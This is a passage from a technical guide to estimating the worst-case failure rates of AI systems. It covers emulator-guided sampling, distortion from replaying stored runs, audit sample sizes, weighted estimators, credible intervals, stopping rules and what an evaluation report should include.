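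The evaluator should also choose the kernel and batch size using scenarios that are not in the test. Bourigault and colleagues used 20 financial questions to settle their design before collecting data on 50 new ones. In each repeat, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury gave every method the same shuffled order of stored results, which makes small differences between methods easier to detect.

### Measuring the errors

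For each arm, the evaluator should report the bias and RMSE of the tail quantile and tail average, how often the 95% intervals contain the true values, and the share of true tail scenarios that the method identified. That share matters because, in the earlier set of 10,000 tasks, an emulator that misses the 40 severe ones can still get the quantile exactly right while identifying at most ten of the 50 tail tasks.

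RMSE alone can favour methods that make a system look too safe. If the true quantile is 10%, an estimate of 5% has half the error of an estimate of 20%. Parulekar and Liu propose a more flexible measure for a true probability q and an estimate p:

L(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−c) dt, integrated from q to p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and a larger c penalizes underestimates more heavily. With c = 0, the loss is half the squared error. With c = 2 and a negligible ε, an estimate of 5% has a loss of 0.31 and one of 20% has a loss of 0.19.

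The choice of c can change which method performs best. In the experiments, multilevel splitting often did better than its strongest competitor when overestimates and underestimates had similar penalties. The competitor, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates had a much larger penalty.

### How stored runs distort small probabilities

Suppose 5,000 scenarios all fail 0.1% of the time, and the evaluator stores 500 runs of each. About 61% of the scenarios will have no stored failures, so they can never fail in the replay. About 72 scenarios will have three or more stored failures. The 25th worst stored rate, which the test would treat as the true tail quantile at α = 0.005, is therefore 0.6%, six times the real value.

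This distortion would also make an emulator that correctly treats the scenarios as alike appear to be wrong, because the differences between the stored rates are pure chance. The evaluator could limit the problem by testing only tails where the scenario at the cutoff has at least 20 stored failures, which is a failure rate of at least 4% with 500 runs per scenario.

For the tail average, the evaluator can also split the stored runs in half, using one half to choose the worst scenarios and the other to measure them. This estimate is too low on average, because some of the chosen scenarios are not among the worst. Choosing and measuring with the same runs gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the two estimates are close, the stored tail average is probably accurate enough for the test.

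Kim and colleagues calculated their true failure rates from a billion draws from their stored answers, which makes the sampling error negligible but doesn't remove the distortion. They also left out nine of their 27 combinations of model and problem template because they saw no failures in about 100,000 inputs, so their tests exclude the most reliable cases. Similarly, Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against ordinary sampling only on prompts that had a non-negligible chance of producing a failure.

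Stored runs can also limit adaptive sampling. In the insurance test, one scenario received 3,790 runs, far more than the 500 available here. And if a method can use each stored result only once, its estimate will exactly match the "true" failure rate once it has used all 500. Drawing with replacement avoids both problems, but the system being tested is then a slightly artificial one whose failure rates are exactly the stored ones.

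### Auditing a single estimate

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the true tail. The most direct check is to draw scenarios at random, regardless of the emulator's predictions, and count how many have scores above the claimed tail quantile. If none of 600 do, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the share of all scenarios above it is less than

1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%

However, a correct estimate will usually fail this test. If exactly 0.5% of scenarios are above the claimed quantile, a random sample of 600 will contain three of them on average, and will contain none only 5% of the time. If the sample contains three, the upper limit on the share is 1.3%. To have a good chance of passing, the evaluator needs a larger audit or a more cautious claim. Even if only 0.1% of scenarios are above the claimed value, an audit of 600 will find none 55% of the time.

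Each audited scenario also needs enough runs to show which side of the quantile it is on. For a quantile of 10%, that takes at least 35 runs per scenario, as calculated earlier, or 21,000 in total. This is more than twice the budget of the insurance tests. For a quantile of 1%, it would take about 380 runs per scenario, or 228,000 in total.

Running each scenario once can give a similar guarantee with fewer total runs if the system almost never fails. If 6,000 random scenarios each pass one run, the overall failure rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence, so no more than 0.5% of scenarios can fail more than 10% of the time. But if 0.5% of scenarios do fail 10% of the time, those 6,000 runs would produce at least three failures on average, too many to support the guarantee.

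Both checks are forms of uniform sampling and require about as many runs, because they don't use similarities between scenarios to reduce the number needed.

Confirming that the tail is at least as bad as the emulator predicts takes far fewer runs. Suppose the evaluator gives 40 fresh runs to each of the 50 scenarios with the worst predictions. If 20% of these 2,000 runs fail, the standard error of the scenarios' average failure rate is 0.9 percentage points. The true tail average can't be lower than the true average of these 50, because the tail is the 50 scenarios that are actually worst. The runs have to be fresh because luck in the earlier runs helped determine which scenarios the emulator ranked worst.

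### Correcting the emulator with random runs

The evaluator can also use random runs to correct the emulator's estimate of the overall failure rate by adding the average residual (the actual result minus the prediction), as in the surrogate-guided importance sampling described earlier. For pass/fail results, this may not save many runs over random sampling alone. In the set of 10,000 tasks, the variance of a single random run is 0.0026. Even if the emulator predicted every task's failure rate perfectly, the variance of the residuals would be 0.0015, because each result is either 0 or 1. A perfect emulator would therefore reduce the number of random runs needed by about 40%.

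The sample doesn't have to be uniform if the evaluator weights the results. Huang and colleagues included such a method, called LURE, among the baselines for ProEval. It draws M of N items without replacement and gives the m-th result the weight

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the method chose that item from those remaining. If all remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1. An item that was ten times likelier than that gets a weight of about 0.1 when M is much smaller than N.

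*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LURE reduced the error in estimating a model's average loss by a median of 32% compared with random testing. LURE did badly in one case, which the paper attributes to many incorrect labels in the dataset. Like the residual correction, LURE can't be applied directly to a tail quantile.

### Credible intervals from the emulator

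Sorokin and Rao derive an interval for the share of cases above a fixed limit. Let pₙ be the emulator's probability that scenario n is above the limit, and let P̂ be the share of scenarios for which pₙ is at least one half. The interval

P̂ ± (1/δ) × (1/N) Σₙ min(pₙ, 1 − pₙ)

contains the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the emulator's probabilities are right. The sum is the number of scenarios that the emulator expects to have put on the wrong side of the limit. By Markov's inequality, the actual number is more than 20 times the expected number at most 5% of the time.

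That factor of 20 makes the interval very wide for a small tail. Suppose the emulator puts 50 of 10,000 scenarios above the limit, and the expected number of misclassifications is ten. The 95% interval for the share above the limit is then 0.5% plus or minus 2 percentage points, or 0% to 2.5% when truncated at zero. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 percentage points would require reducing the expected number of misclassifications to 0.5.

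In Sorokin and Rao's tests, the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval suggested. These tests had no run-to-run noise, and Sorokin and Rao leave noisy simulations for future work. The inequality needs only the probabilities pₙ, so an evaluator could take them from an emulator fitted to noisy runs.

Even an interval this wide can be wrong if the emulator is wrong. If the pilot missed a cluster, the emulator would give a task in that cluster a probability close to zero of exceeding the limit, so the task would add almost nothing to the interval's width. Sorokin and Rao caution that their results depend heavily on the choice of kernel.

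### When to stop searching

In the two-stage procedure described earlier, Booth and Renganathan use the evaluations left after the search to replace the emulator's least certain predictions with actual results. On three of four test functions, this gave a more accurate estimate than spending the whole budget on the search. In a simulation of airflow around a wing, with a budget of 500 evaluations, they stopped the search after 180 in one trial and 160 in the other. The two final estimates of the failure probability differed by only about 2%.

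They warn against replacing the emulator's predictions with noisy results. A task that fails 12% of the time will usually pass its next run, but its failure rate is still above a 10% limit. An AI evaluator should instead repeat the borderline tasks and add the results to the emulator.

Their stopping rule also needs changing. It compares each change in the estimated failure share p with √(p(1 − p)/M), where M is the number of cases the emulator predicts. For a share of 0.5% and a list of 10,000 scenarios, this equals about seven scenarios, however noisy the runs are. An AI evaluator could instead stop when two successive batches change the estimate by less than the standard error of the tail average. Booth and Renganathan raised their minimum of ten observed failures to 40 for the wing simulation. With noisy runs, 100 failures spread over many scenarios would be a safer minimum. The evaluator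 should set the rule in advance and finish the random reserve before stopping.

Some results are reasons to continue the search even if the estimate looks stable. One is a failure count well above the emulator's prediction. For example, if the emulator is right to expect one failure in 1,000 random runs, the chance of seeing five or more is only about 0.4%. Other reasons are a tail estimate that changes substantially with another reasonable kernel, or a second pilot that produces a very different list of worst scenarios.

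### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge the estimate:

- The scenario list or population, α, the model version and the temperature.
- The number of pilot, adaptive and random runs, the number of human labels, and the total cost.
- The tail quantile and tail average, with intervals that include uncertainty about the grader.
- The overall failure rate from the random runs alone, and the upper limit it sets on the tail average.
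- The emulator's inputs and kernel, and how well it predicted high scores in held-out scenarios.
- The raw failure counts for the worst scenarios.
- The number of scenarios with few or no runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that evaluators should regard such scenarios as unexamined, not as verified safe.
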